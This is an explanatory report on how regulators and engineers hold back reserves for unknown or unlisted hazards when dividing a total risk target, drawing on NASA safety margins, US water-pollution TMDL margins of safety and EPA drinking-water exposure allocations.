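# Reserves for unknown hazards when a total risk target is divided

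## What a reserve for unknown hazards is

Regulators and companies often limit the total harm that many sources may cause together, and then give each source a part of that limit, called its allocation. The limit, called the total risk target, can be a maximum overall probability of harm or a maximum total load of a pollutant. For example, a space agency that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew on a flight might allow the engines 4 chances in 1,000, the heat shield 3, and everything else on its list of hazards another 3. Each engineering team then has to show that its system stays within its allocation. If all the teams succeed and the list is complete, the flight meets the target. A reserve is a part of the target that the agency leaves unallocated in case the list is incomplete.

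Water pollution limits provide a working example. Under the Clean Water Act, US states calculate a total maximum daily load (TMDL) for waters that fail their quality standards. The TMDL is the maximum amount of a pollutant that can enter the water without breaking the standard. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) separates point sources that need a permit, such as wastewater treatment plants, from all other sources, including natural background. *Third Party TMDLs* (Werbach, 2010), a set of slides on how the EPA reviews these limits, divides a load of 100 pounds into 25 for the point sources, 60 for the other sources and 15 for a margin of safety, which is subtracted before the rest is allocated.

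That margin is only one of the things a planner might hold back. A full budget reads:

Total risk target = sum of allocations + growth allowance + uncertainty margin + reserve

Suppose a family has $40,000 to renovate a house. Builders quote $30,000 for the jobs on the list. The family adds an uncertainty margin of $3,000 because work can cost more than quoted. It also sets aside a growth allowance of $4,000 for a new item of a known kind, a second child's bedroom that is due next year and will be much like the first child's. The last $3,000 is the reserve, which is for anything nobody has thought of. If the builders lift the kitchen floor and find an old well, the family pays for it out of the reserve, unless it has already spent that money on the bedroom.

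The same house shows the difference between an unlisted hazard and an underestimated one. The well was unlisted because the budget had no line for it. A roof that was quoted at $9,000 but costs $20,000 was listed but underestimated. A second opinion could have caught the error in the roof quote, but there was no figure for the well to check.

Contractors on large engineering projects routinely have to carry reserves for cost, schedule and mass, as Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett point out in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper written for NASA. Safety policies for spacecraft, reactors and nuclear weapons have traditionally required no such margin on the calculated probability of an accident. Benjamin and colleagues argue that omitting the margin amounts to assuming that the unknown risks are small compared with the known ones.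 They concede that a safety margin is harder to size than a cost reserve, because a cost overrun shows up in the accounts while the project runs, whereas the loss probability of a new system can only be estimated with a model.

Real schemes rarely keep the terms of the budget separate. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Overview of TMDLs* gives an equation with two kinds of allocation, a margin of safety for uncertainty in those allocations, and a "reserve capacity" for future growth. The equation has no term for sources missing from the inventory. Practitioners also disagree about whether one term may cover another's purpose. Werbach insists that the margin of safety is not for future growth and that nobody may draw on it later. According to *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety*, a margin can also cover unknown population growth and the effects of climate change. A single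 figure that covers all these purposes may look large but leave nothing for unknown hazards.

### Explicit and implicit margins

An explicit margin is a number subtracted from the target. An implicit margin comes from cautious assumptions in the calculation and is not stated separately. EPA's *Guidelines for Reviewing TMDLs under Existing Regulations issued in 1992* (2002) accept either kind, provided that the state identifies the load it has set aside or describes its cautious assumptions. In Minnesota, MPCA (2017) counts caution in the water quality standard and in the choice of critical conditions as an implicit margin, and lets planners use an explicit margin instead or as well.

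Suppose a modeller uses a river's flow in the driest weeks to calculate that it can carry 100 pounds of a pollutant a day, when it could carry 130 in an ordinary week. For most of the year, the extra 30 pounds protect against any source of the pollutant, listed or not, but in a dry week that margin disappears. A cautious assumption like this may happen to do part of a reserve's job, but the size of the margin is unknown until someone repeats the calculation with best estimates.

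Cautious assumptions work less directly in accident analysis. A pessimistic failure rate for a pump raises the total risk that the analyst reports, so the designers have to keep the actual risk from listed hazards further below the target than they would with an accurate rate. That margin may happen to cover an unlisted hazard, although the pessimistic rate does nothing to prevent an accident that doesn't involve a pump.

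### The list of scenarios and the category for everything else

For accidents, the counterpart of a pollution inventory is a list of scenarios. Probabilistic risk assessment is the method of writing such a list, estimating the probability of each scenario and adding them up. Its usual definition of risk comes from two American analysts, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still cites it. To ask about a risk, on their account, is to ask three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set:

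R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick preferred the set to the more familiar "probability times consequence" because multiplying makes a rare catastrophe look the same as a frequent nuisance. They also held that risk is relative to the observer. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who did not know that some people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in for his letters carried no risk, and given what he knew, he would have been right. Similarly, a hazard is unlisted because a particular team does not know about it, and another team may have listed it.

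This definition is open to an objection that critics had already made to the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 US study that pioneered the method for nuclear plants. They argued that because the possible scenarios are endless and any list is finite, the analysis leaves out the very accidents that a sensible person worries about. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point about the method but denied that it counted against building reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. Their reply holds only if the gaps are of similar size. Benjamin and colleagues found that the hidden part of the risk shrinks as a system gains operating experience, so the gap should be larger for a new technology than for a mature one.

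Kaplan and Garrick added one more category, numbered N+1, for every scenario not already on the list, which makes the list complete by definition. They admitted that this looks like a logical trick, but defended it because it turns a worry about missing scenarios into the numerical question of what probability to assign to the extra category. They proposed to estimate that probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, using the fact that no scenario of this kind has happened yet.

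A record with no unlisted accidents is much better evidence against frequent ones than against rare ones. If unlisted accidents occur at a steady rate of φ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). After 1,000 reactor-years without one, a rate of 1 in 100 is all but ruled out, because it would produce such a record only about 5 times in 100,000. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce it 90% of the time, so the record is hardly evidence against it. As Kaplan and Garrick explain, any unlisted scenario that had occurred would also have gone onto the list. The count for the extra category therefore stays at zero however often unlisted accidents have surprised the analysts, and a history of additions to the list would be more informative.

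Unaided judgement tends to make the residual category too small. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, studied what happens when an experimenter removes branches from a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure. People should move all the probability of the missing branches to the branch marked "all other", but they move only part of it. An analyst who estimates the residual category by intuition will probably make the same mistake.

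It is also not settled what a complete list of scenarios would look like. In *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), Kaplan later asked for all the possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones", which presupposes that someone can tell which ones are important. In *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001), Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick observed that different methods of finding scenarios can give different lists for the same problem. In *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (2018), Tosoni, Salo and Zio found no consensus in that field on what "comprehensive" should mean.

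The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes contributors to risk that analysts know about but leave out, as when a plant has no earthquake study, from those that nobody has recognised. For the known omissions, it expects the plant's owner either to extend the analysis or to show, with deliberately pessimistic figures, that they do not matter. It relies on safety margins and similar protections for the unrecognised ones. Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, called incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis and attributed much of the incompleteness to analysts and owners who do only what the regulations require. If Garrick is right, a large reserve takes up room in the risk budget and can also give analysts and owners an excuse to list fewer hazards.

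### From a ratio to a reserve share

The total probability of harm is the sum over the N listed scenarios plus the probability of the residual category, N+1. No probability is negative, so if the estimates for the listed scenarios are accurate, their sum is a lower bound on the true risk. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) concludes that probabilistic risk assessment systematically underestimates risk, most of all for new systems. Pessimistic estimates for the listed scenarios, or counting one accident under two headings, can offset the error, but nobody should rely on either to match its size.

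The size of the reserve follows from the unknown-to-known ratio, r: the risk from unlisted and underestimated hazards divided by the risk the analysis had counted. Call the target T and the counted risk K. The uncounted risk is then rK, and the two together must not exceed the target:

K + rK ≤ T, so K ≤ T/(1 + r)

The known sources can have at most T/(1 + r) between them. What remains is T − T/(1 + r), or T × r/(1 + r), and dividing by T gives the reserve share, the reserve as a fraction of the target:

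Reserve share = r/(1 + r)

| Unknown-to-known ratio, r | Reserve share | Left for known sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

Werbach mentions a 10% margin but denies that it is any kind of standard for water. Such a margin is enough only if the uncounted risk is no more than about a ninth of the counted risk. Benjamin and colleagues consider a ratio of 4 typical of complex systems with little or no operating experience. At that ratio, the space agency that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew must reserve 8 chances in 1,000 for unknown hazards and fit everything on its list into the other 2. At the top of the range, going from a ratio of 4 to 9 adds only ten percentage points to the reserve but halves the risk allowed for known sources.

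Some published figures give the ratio of total risk to known risk, which is r + 1. A system whose true risk is five times the calculated risk has an r of 4 and needs a reserve of 80%. Everett and Dezfuli use a completeness factor, which is the known risk divided by the total, so the reserve share is 1 minus that factor. In their illustration, an analysis finds a 10% chance of failure, while engineers familiar with similar systems would put the total at 30%. The factor is therefore one third, and the reserve share is 67%. Strictly, the unknown causes have a probability of 22% rather than 20%, because known and unknown causes will sometimes occur together. This overlap is negligible at the small probabilities of most safety targets.

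The engineers' 30% represents a judgement about the whole system, and such judgements can rest on the track record of similar systems. Everett and Dezfuli note that launch vehicle failure rates have historically fallen no lower than about 1 in 200, so few people would believe a figure below 1 in 500 for a new design, even if the risks of its listed scenarios added up to less. The total cannot be estimated this way when there is no comparable family of systems.

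The formula also assumes that r stays the same when designers reduce the known risks. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that many safety measures are general. After a piece of foam caused the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia, NASA began to inspect the spacecraft in orbit, which also protected later crews against damage from meteoroids and debris. They accept that a narrow fix, aimed at one scenario, has no such effect. Whether the unknown risk falls with the known risk can determine whether a target is achievable. If the known risk is 5 in 1,000, the unknown risk is 20 in 1,000 and the target is 10 in 1,000, cutting the known risk to 2 meets the target if the unknown risk falls in proportion, to 8. If the unknown risk stays at 20, the target can't be met even by eliminating the known risk.

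Since r usually comes from accident records that mix unlisted hazards with underestimated ones, the reserve calculated from it has to cover both. A budget that also includes a separate uncertainty margin will count some of the same error twice, unless the records make it possible to split r into the two parts. A growth allowance doesn't cause this problem, because future sources of a known kind belong with the known sources and have to fit within the same T/(1 + r).

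There are four questions to ask about any margin, whether or not its makers intended it as a reserve. How large is it, as a share of the target? How did the people who chose it justify the number? Does it cover growth, errors about known sources, or hazards that nobody had listed? Has anyone tested it against what happened afterwards, and how?

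## The margin of safety in US water pollution limits

US law requires a margin of safety in every total maximum daily load. States had written nearly 50,000 of these by 2013, according to *Clean Water Act* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, which the agency last updated in June 2026, gives the budget as an equation:

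TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

WLA stands for the allocations to sources with permits, LA for the allocations to all other sources, and MOS for the margin of safety. Under section 303(d) of the Clean Water Act, the margin must account for "any lack of knowledge" about how discharge limits affect water quality.

Suppose a lake can take in 1,000 kg of phosphorus a year and still meet its standard. It now receives 1,200 kg: 300 from a sewage plant, 800 from farms and 100 from natural background. With no margin, and no cut required from the plant, the farms would have to cut 200 kg. If the state holds back 10%, or 100 kg, as a margin of safety, 900 kg remain to allocate. The plant keeps its 300 and the background its 100, which leaves 500 for the farms. They now have to cut 300 kg, which is 50% more than they would without the margin.

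### What an implicit margin is worth

The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Margin of safety* (2017) lists three explicit and three implicit ways to build in a margin. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Approach | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Aim for a level stricter than the standard | Aim for 18 micrograms of phosphorus per litre when the standard is 20 |
| Explicit | Add a safety factor to the estimated loads | Count 800 kg from farms as 880 |
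| Explicit | Hold back part of the load the water can take | Allocate 900 kg out of 1,000 |
| Implicit | Make cautious assumptions when setting the target load | Assume a dry year, with less water to dilute the phosphorus |
| Implicit | Make cautious assumptions about sources and how much reaches the water | Assume that the farms' cattle produce more manure than average |
| Implicit | Make cautious assumptions about restoration | Assume that grass strips along streams remove 40% of the phosphorus when trials found 60% |

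The agency asks planners to document each cautious assumption, but not to calculate how many kilograms it is worth. This can cause problems, as it did for Lake Champlain, which lies between Vermont, New York and Quebec. Vermont's 2002 phosphorus TMDL covered nine segments of the lake and had only an implicit margin. EPA staff had worried that an earlier draft lacked an adequate margin, so they suggested two cautious assumptions in the lake model that the state could cite. Vermont cited them and EPA approved the plan. After the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, sued in 2008, EPA agreed to reconsider its approval and published the result in *Lake Champlain Phosphorus TMDL Disapproval* (2011).

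The first assumption was that more phosphorus would settle on the lake bed than the model had calculated. Sewage plants release phosphorus mostly in dissolved form, while in runoff it mostly clings to particles, which sink. Vermont expected its plan to raise the ratio of particle-bound to dissolved phosphorus from about 2:1 to 3:1. This was true of the lake as a whole, but EPA found that four of the nine segments got no benefit. One had no sewage plants to clean up. In another, St. Albans Bay, the plan allowed the plants to discharge more than before, and the ratio would fall from 9:1 to about 2:1.

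The second assumption was that the model predicted average concentrations below the standard in six of the nine segments. However, Vermont had set the model to give only a 50% chance of meeting the standard. The whole 95% range of the prediction was below the standard in just one segment. Four segments therefore had no margin from either assumption, and EPA withdrew its approval.

EPA could have done this check in 2002, since the loads and allocations it used were already in the file. The case is a good reason to count an implicit margin as zero until someone has quantified it for each place it is supposed to protect. *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety* shows that this is feasible, with worked examples for germs, toxic substances, excess nutrients and overheated streams.

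### Where the 10% comes from

In *Margin of Safety in TMDLs*, Nunoo, Anderson and colleagues (2020) used natural language processing software to extract the margins from the text of a sample of TMDLs in EPA's tracking database, all approved between 2002 and 2016. The most common value across the states and territories was 10% of the load the water could take. Planners set 84% of the explicit margins without using any method of estimating uncertainty. Nunoo's thesis, *Utility of Watershed Models* (2020), adds that few of these planners gave any reason for their choice.

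Margins were generally larger for lakes, and Nunoo found that they also varied by state, EPA region and the amount of data available. Planners who set larger margins where data are scarce are responding, at least roughly, to uncertainty. Differences between states are harder to interpret because states differ in their waters as well as in how they set margins.

The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency has traditionally reserved 10% as the margin of safety, a figure that also appeared in examples in federal guidance. The agency concedes in its own guidance that, unless planners use a statistical analysis or one of the first two explicit methods, "it is difficult to provide a scientific justification of this value". It suggests that they attribute the figure to professional judgement and explain that it leaves reasonable and achievable allocations. Achievability is a legitimate concern, but it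 depends on what the sources can manage, not on how wrong the model might be.

Model errors are often much larger than 10%. The National Research Council's *Assessing the TMDL Approach to Water Quality Management* (2001), a review by a committee of scientists, cites errors of about 30% to 40% for simple models that predict a lake's average phosphorus or nitrogen from measured loads. Suppose that the error has a standard deviation σ, that it follows a bell curve and that the concentration rises in proportion to the load. The margin needed for a given chance of meeting the standard is then

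Margin = 1 − 1/(1 + zσ)

where z is 1.28 for a 90% chance and 1.64 for 95%. With an error of 30%, a margin of 10% gives about a 64% chance of meeting the standard, compared with 50% for no margin at all. A 90% chance needs a margin of 28%, and a 95% chance needs 33%. This is a rough calculation, and a model fitted to one well-studied lake may do better, but under these assumptions the usual margin provides only modest protection even against errors about known sources.

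The National Research Council called the typical margin arbitrary and urged EPA to require an uncertainty analysis instead. It pointed out that better models would save money by allowing a smaller margin and therefore fewer controls. Kenneth Reckhow, who chaired the committee, was still criticizing the practice twelve years later. *Should TMDL Modeling Include Uncertainty Analysis?* (Reckhow 2013) proposed setting the margin as a multiple of the prediction error, with the multiple depending on how averse decision makers are to missing the standard. Reckhow also used an anecdote to explain why modellers leave the error out. As a graduate student, Reckhow persuaded some consultants to offer a client in New Hampshire an uncertainty analysis. The client replied that the previous consultants hadn't mentioned uncertainty, and asked what was wrong with the new model.

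### The court case over New York's reservoirs

Environmental groups challenged the 10% figure in court over New York City's drinking water. Phosphorus from sewage and runoff was feeding algae in the 19 upstate reservoirs that supply the city. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) sued in 1994 to have limits set, and in 1997 New York State submitted TMDLs for 18 of the reservoirs. EPA approved eight and decided the other ten reservoirs were not polluted enough to need one. The state had estimated each reservoir's critical load, the most phosphorus it could receive without excessive algae, and typically set the TMDL at 90% of that load.

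NRDC argued that the record did not show that the 10% margin dealt with "any lack of knowledge", as the Act requires, and that there was no scientific or mathematical basis for choosing 10% over any other percentage. EPA replied that there was no standard for choosing a margin and that it had relied on professional judgement and the available information. It also argued that a larger margin was unnecessary because the model's predictions matched the observed concentrations closely enough. New York had accepted the model for a reservoir if its prediction came within 20% of the measured concentration. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, found EPA's reasoning acceptable in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Muszynski* (2001).

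New York's test allowed the model an error of 20%, which is weak support for a 10% margin of safety. A model could pass by predicting 16 micrograms per litre for a reservoir that held 20. If the same proportional error carried over to the future, a limit meant to bring the concentration down to 18 would only bring it to 22.5, above the state's guidance value of 20. Such an error would do less harm because the state took the critical loads from measurements and used the model mainly to divide the load between sources. But the National Research Council also warned that a comparison with observations understates the error when the test data are much like the data used to fit the model.

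The Second Circuit upheld the margin, though it acknowledged that EPA could set it with "an uncomfortable degree of discretion". The court refused to demand a rigorous method because that would prevent the agency from acting on a clear danger whose size nobody could measure. It gave some weight to the state's plan to revise these first-phase limits as data came in. The judges wrote that NRDC's challenge would have had more force if a widely used and reliable method had existed and EPA had ignored it. The court also held that a "daily" load need not be expressed as a daily amount, but it sent the case back for EPA to explain why an annual limit suited a pollutant that fluctuates with the seasons.

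The judges had to decide whether EPA had acted arbitrarily, which is a much easier test for the agency to pass than having to show that 10% was enough. Their reasoning also depends on the state of the science. *Model Uncertainty Analysis and the Margin of Safety* (2022), a chapter in an American Society of Civil Engineers manual, describes several probabilistic methods for calculating a margin, so a challenger today would have more methods to cite. But the chapter says practitioners may find them helpful in future TMDLs, which suggests they are not yet routine.

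### Strict controls where least is known

A serious objection to calculating the margin properly is that a lake needs a larger margin when less is known about it, which leaves less for the sources. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency warns that the TMDLs with the least information would then impose the strictest controls, perhaps too strict to be practical. It considers this backwards, because expensive controls should rest on a sound understanding of the problem.

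If the prediction error for the lake in the example were 60%, a 95% chance of meeting the standard would require a margin of about half the limit. Natural background would take up 100 of the remaining 500 kg, leaving 400 kg for the farms and the sewage plant, which now release 1,100 kg between them.

A large margin gives pollution sources a reason to pay for better data because, as the Minnesota agency notes, a more detailed analysis can justify a smaller margin and cheaper controls. This does little for a poor rural district that cannot afford the study or the controls.

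Dilks and Freedman (2004), in *Improved Consideration of the Margin of Safety in Total Maximum Daily Load Development*, identified this objection as one of three obstacles to a rigorous margin. The others were that few practitioners had experience of calculating the uncertainty and that no policy said how much protection the margin should give. Their remedy has three steps:

1. Policymakers choose the level of protection, for example a 90% chance of meeting the standard.
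2. Planners choose an explicit or implicit approach and work out the margin that it provides, converting implicit margins into numbers.
3. Planners check whether the sources can realistically meet the resulting limits. If they can't, the state may turn to adaptive management, which means starting with what is feasible, monitoring the water and adjusting the plan.

The first step is the most useful because it makes someone responsible for a choice that the 10% convention hides. A state that uses a 10% margin everywhere also accepts some probability of failure, but it never states that probability, which will differ from lake to lake. Nunoo found that for a model of Ferson Creek that predicted too little pollution, a margin of 0.04 milligrams per litre left about a 10% chance of breaking the standard.

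Minnesota's own answer is similar to the third step. Under its phased approach, the state sets allocations from the best data it has, the sources begin to cut, and further monitoring shows whether the cuts are enough. This avoids impractical limits but accepts a higher chance of failure during the first phase. It also relies on someone revising the limits later. New York did revise its limits, and EPA approved second-phase TMDLs in October 2000, although NRDC maintained that most of its objections still applied. Elsewhere the record is poor. When GAO asked three members of the National Research Council's committee to review 25 TMDLs that were more than five years old, they found that 15 had no features to help ensure revision.

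Phasing suits phosphorus because monitoring can show that a lake is over its limit, and the sources can then cut their discharges further. It is less suited to rare catastrophes, because one may happen before there is any other clear sign that the allocations were too generous.

### Unlisted sources and other gaps

The words "any lack of knowledge" are broad enough to include an unlisted source, since a missing source would change how discharge limits relate to water quality. In practice, planners size and describe the margin as protection against errors about things they already know of. New York said its 10% covered modelling uncertainty and year-to-year changes in water flow and in the reservoirs' response. EPA currently says the margin is meant to cover uncertainty in how well pollutant reductions will achieve the standard. In this report's terms, that is an uncertainty margin, not a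 reserve. Some states also include growth in it.

The margin may nevertheless absorb a missing source by accident. Suppose an old landfill leaks 80 kg of phosphorus a year into the example lake, and the planners attribute it to the farms. The lake's total is still right because they measured it, but the farms release 720 kg, not 800. Measures designed to cut farm runoff from 800 kg to 500 will then cut it from 720 to 450. The lake receives 930 kg including the landfill's share, which is 30 over the allocations but still below the 1,000 it can take. If a source appears only after the measurements, the measured total does not include it, and its phosphorus has to fit into whatever part of the 100 kg margin has not been used up by model error. Accident analysts have no equivalent of this measured total.

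Other hazards fall outside the budget because each TMDL covers only one pollutant. The National Research Council noted that limiting a pollutant may not restore a water body that is also being harmed by altered flows or invasive species. In the review for GAO, the experts found that 17 of the 25 TMDLs did not show that addressing the identified causes would help the water meet its standards.

The standard itself may also be wrong. Reckhow, Stow and Borsuk (2002), in *Uncertainty Between the Criterion and the Designated Use*, argued that the margin ignores the gap between the measured criterion, such as a phosphorus concentration, and the use it is supposed to protect. In the New York case, the guidance value of 20 micrograms came from surveys that asked people about algae and whether a lake was fit for recreation, and the state admitted that drinking water might need a different value. NRDC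 raised this too, but the court deferred to EPA, partly because the value was below the 25 micrograms that EPA recommended for controlling algae. If the right value were half as high, holding back 10% of the load would do little to correct the error.

### Whether the waters recovered

In the last broad survey, GAO asked state officials about a random sample of 191 TMDLs that were more than five years old, and received answers for 177. Pollution had fallen in many of the waters, but few had fully met their standards. The officials reported that 83% of TMDLs had achieved their targets for point sources such as factories, but only 20% had done so for nonpoint sources such as farms. Factories must comply with permits, while the Clean Water Act relies largely on voluntary measures for farms. EPA had estimated that, at past rates of funding and restoration, it would take more than 1,000 years to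 restore all the waters damaged by nonpoint pollution.

These results are weak evidence of whether 10% is enough. If the farms in the example never cut their 800 kg, the lake still receives 1,200 kg, and a margin of 100 kg makes no difference. A fair test would count how many waters reached the standard among those where every source had met its allocation. GAO's overall figures do not separate those waters from the rest.

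Lake Champlain has the same problem. In its 2011 review, EPA found only one programme in Vermont's plan that gave reasonable assurance of specific cuts in runoff, and it would remove just 0.3 of the 80.5 tonnes of phosphorus a year that the plan needed to cut. By August 2015, when EPA proposed new limits that required a 34% cut in Vermont's phosphorus, concentrations had not fallen significantly in any part of the lake and were still rising in some, according to the Water Environment Federation (2015), an association of water professionals. The missing margin of safety was a flaw in Vermont's plan, but even a large margin would not have cleaned up the lake without the cuts in runoff.

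## Reserves shared between future growth and unknown sources

Once a state allocates a lake's margin of safety to new dischargers, the margin no longer protects the lake, even if it was the right size. State rules differ on whether this is allowed.

### One margin or two

Minnesota's Rule 7052.0200, *Total Maximum Daily Loads* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2017), requires a total maximum daily load (TMDL) for certain pollutants in the Lake Superior basin to include allocations for sources with permits, allocations for all other sources, and a margin of safety that "includes a portion reserved for future growth". The margin must also account for technical uncertainties. Planners who leave part of the load unallocated must state the amount, but the rule does not require them to say how much of it is for growth.

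The rule also lets planners provide the margin through cautious modelling assumptions, which makes the growth portion hard to identify. A state can issue a permit for 20 kg out of 100 kg that it has set aside, but not against an assumption that next year will be dry.

This wording does not come from the federal rules. EPA (1995) published guidance for the Great Lakes, and the surrounding states must adopt procedures at least as protective. J. J. Keller's *40 CFR 132 Appendix F Great Lakes Water Quality Initiative Implementation Procedures* (2022), a compliance publisher's copy of the federal text, separately deducts a margin of safety "and any capacity reserved for future growth" from the load the water can take. Minnesota's sentences on technical uncertainty match the federal ones almost word for word, but Minnesota leaves out the separate deduction for growth. It also drops the federal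 requirement that the margin be "sufficient" to account for the uncertainties and requires only that it account for them.

Minnesota's rule can be read as letting planners calculate separate amounts for uncertainty and growth and call the sum a margin of safety, which would be harmless. The state's pollution agency already gives growth its own term in its general guidance. It would be a problem if planners treated the customary 10% as covering both uncertainty and growth.

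Oregon and Wisconsin separate the allowance for future growth from the allowance for uncertainty. *Establishing Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, in the Oregon Administrative Rules, defines the margin of safety as an allowance for uncertainty, including errors in estimating, modelling and monitoring pollution. Future growth and new or expanded sources have their own "reserve capacity", which planners may set at zero if they explain why. Rules that the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources created in 1981 and amended in 1985 also listed reserve capacity and the margin of safety as separate parts of the total. Both were zero unless another section of the rules specified otherwise, so listing them separately did not guarantee that anything was reserved for either. According to J. J. Keller, the federal procedure, which requires a sufficient margin, has applied directly in Wisconsin's part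 of the Great Lakes system since December 2000.

Oregon's reserve capacity is set aside for growth, so it covers only new or expanding sources. An old landfill that has leaked phosphorus for decades is neither, so only the margin of safety can cover it.

### What is left after growth

Suppose the state holds back 10% of the 1,000 kg of phosphorus that the lake can receive each year, as a combined margin for growth and error. Over the next few years, it lawfully permits a cheese factory and a new suburb's sewage works to release 60 kg a year between them, which leaves 40 kg in the margin.

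With the original 100 kg reserve, the lake could meet its standard even if phosphorus concentrations were 11% higher than the model predicted, but with 40 kg, an error of just over 4% would put it over the limit. If the model's error has a standard deviation of 30%, as in the earlier calculation, the chance of meeting the standard falls from 64% to 56%.

| Permitted to new dischargers | Margin left | Model error it can absorb | Chance of meeting the standard | If an unlisted source adds 80 kg |
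|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 100 kg | 11% | 64% | 20 kg to spare |
| 30 kg | 70 kg | 8% | 60% | 10 kg over |
| 60 kg | 40 kg | 4% | 56% | 40 kg over |
| 100 kg | 0 kg | 0% | 50% | 80 kg over |

These figures assume that every source uses its full allocation. The last column also assumes that the model is accurate. In practice, the same margin would have to cover both model error and any unlisted source.

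Keeping the two reserves separate means larger cuts for the farms. With 100 kg reserved for error and another 60 kg for growth, the state can allocate only 840 kg. If the existing sewage plant and natural background keep their 300 and 100 kg, the farms are left with 440 kg instead of 500, and they have to cut 360 kg instead of 300. A combined margin spares the farms the extra 60 kg cut, but people who use the lake then face a higher chance that it will fail its standard.

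Growth tends to use up a shared reserve first because someone applies for it. A company that wants to build a factory can tell officials how much phosphorus it will release and how many people it will employ, and it will complain if they refuse. Nobody argues for keeping 80 kg free in case there is an undiscovered landfill. Each new discharge is also small, so no single permit seems to remove the protection against unknown sources. New dischargers can also make surprises more likely, because planners fitted the model to the lake as it was before those dischargers arrived.

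Suppose that the state permits another 10 kg at the start of each year, and that each year there is a 3% chance that an unlisted source of 80 kg will turn up. The source fits within the margin only in the first two years. There is a 46% chance that it turns up within 20 years, and if it does, there is an 87% chance that the margin is already too small. The margin is empty from the tenth year. A reserve closed to growth would still hold its full 100 kg in the twentieth year.

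### Room for other sources of a chemical

EPA leaves room for other sources in a different way when it decides how much of a chemical may be in drinking water, or in the rivers and lakes that supply water and fish. For most effects other than cancer, it starts from a reference dose, the amount a person can take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk of harm. Because people may also get the chemical from food and air, EPA allots only a share of the reference dose to water. This share is called the relative source contribution.

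EPA's drinking water programme already kept this share between 20% and 80%, and EPA's *Revisions to the Methodology for Deriving Ambient Water Quality Criteria* (2000) extended the range to rivers and lakes. The previous guidelines, from 1980, had recommended first subtracting exposure through food and air. The agency usually lacked reliable data on those exposures, so in practice it subtracted nothing and allowed drinking water and fish to account for the whole dose.

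The 20% figure is now EPA's default when it expects other sources but lacks the data to measure them. It assumes that food and other sources account for the remaining 80%. Although that is a large share to withhold from water, most of it is for existing sources that EPA could name, so it may not be available for an unexpected one.

The 80% ceiling leaves something closer to a true reserve. EPA recommends giving water this share when a chemical's uses and properties show that no other source is likely. The remaining 20% is for people whose exposure, "from any or several sources", is higher than the data indicate. It covers underestimated and unlisted sources, and none of it is set aside for a known source. This is enough if the uncounted exposure is no more than a quarter of the counted exposure. EPA conceded that this might not always be so, and thought that future work on cumulative risk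 might show that 80% is too high a share for water. Participants in the methodology's peer review workshop had also raised that concern.

A minimum share for water can allow total exposure to exceed the reference dose. If food already supplied 95% of the reference dose, a water limit set at 20% would allow a total of 115%. According to EPA, officials would then have to decide how to reduce exposures.

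Between the floor and the ceiling, the size of the reserve depends on the method. Suppose the reference dose is 100 micrograms a day, and people now get 30 from food and 20 from water. If EPA subtracts the 30 from food, it can allot the other 70 to water, and total exposure can reach 100. Under the percentage method, water gets 40% of the reference dose, or 40 micrograms, because it supplies 40% of current exposure. With food still at 30, the total can reach only 70, which leaves 30 in reserve.

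EPA preferred the percentage method for chemicals that have limits in more than one medium. It argued that emissions and discharges keep changing, and that a water limit should not use up the "space" between total exposure and the reference dose. With pesticides, for instance, later decisions may allow residues on food to take up more of the dose. This is an argument for a growth allowance. If food in the example grows to its own 60%, the cushion disappears, leaving no room for an unlisted source. When only one medium needs a limit, EPA allows subtraction, and then only the 80% ceiling preserves any room.

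Several commenters called the relative source contribution an unnecessary safety factor, because the reference dose already contains allowances for uncertainty. EPA's Science Advisory Board had also raised concerns in 1993. The agency replied that the existing allowances deal with what a chemical does inside the body, not with how many sources it comes from. The distinction is sound, although a generous allowance for toxicity will incidentally protect against some extra exposure.

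EPA does not use the relative source contribution for carcinogens whose risk it assumes rises in proportion to the dose. For these, it limits the added lifetime risk from water and fish, normally to 1 in a million, and sets no total for all sources. It explained that limits for air, food and water are often based on different levels of risk, so there is no common figure to divide. Without a total, EPA also cannot hold part of it back as a reserve.

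### A cap on each source of radiation

Radiation experts also assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, but they do limit the total dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations guide national regulators, limits the dose to a member of the public from all regulated sources to 1 millisievert (mSv) a year. This limit excludes medical treatment and natural background radiation. A separate cap, called a dose constraint, applies to each source at the planning stage.

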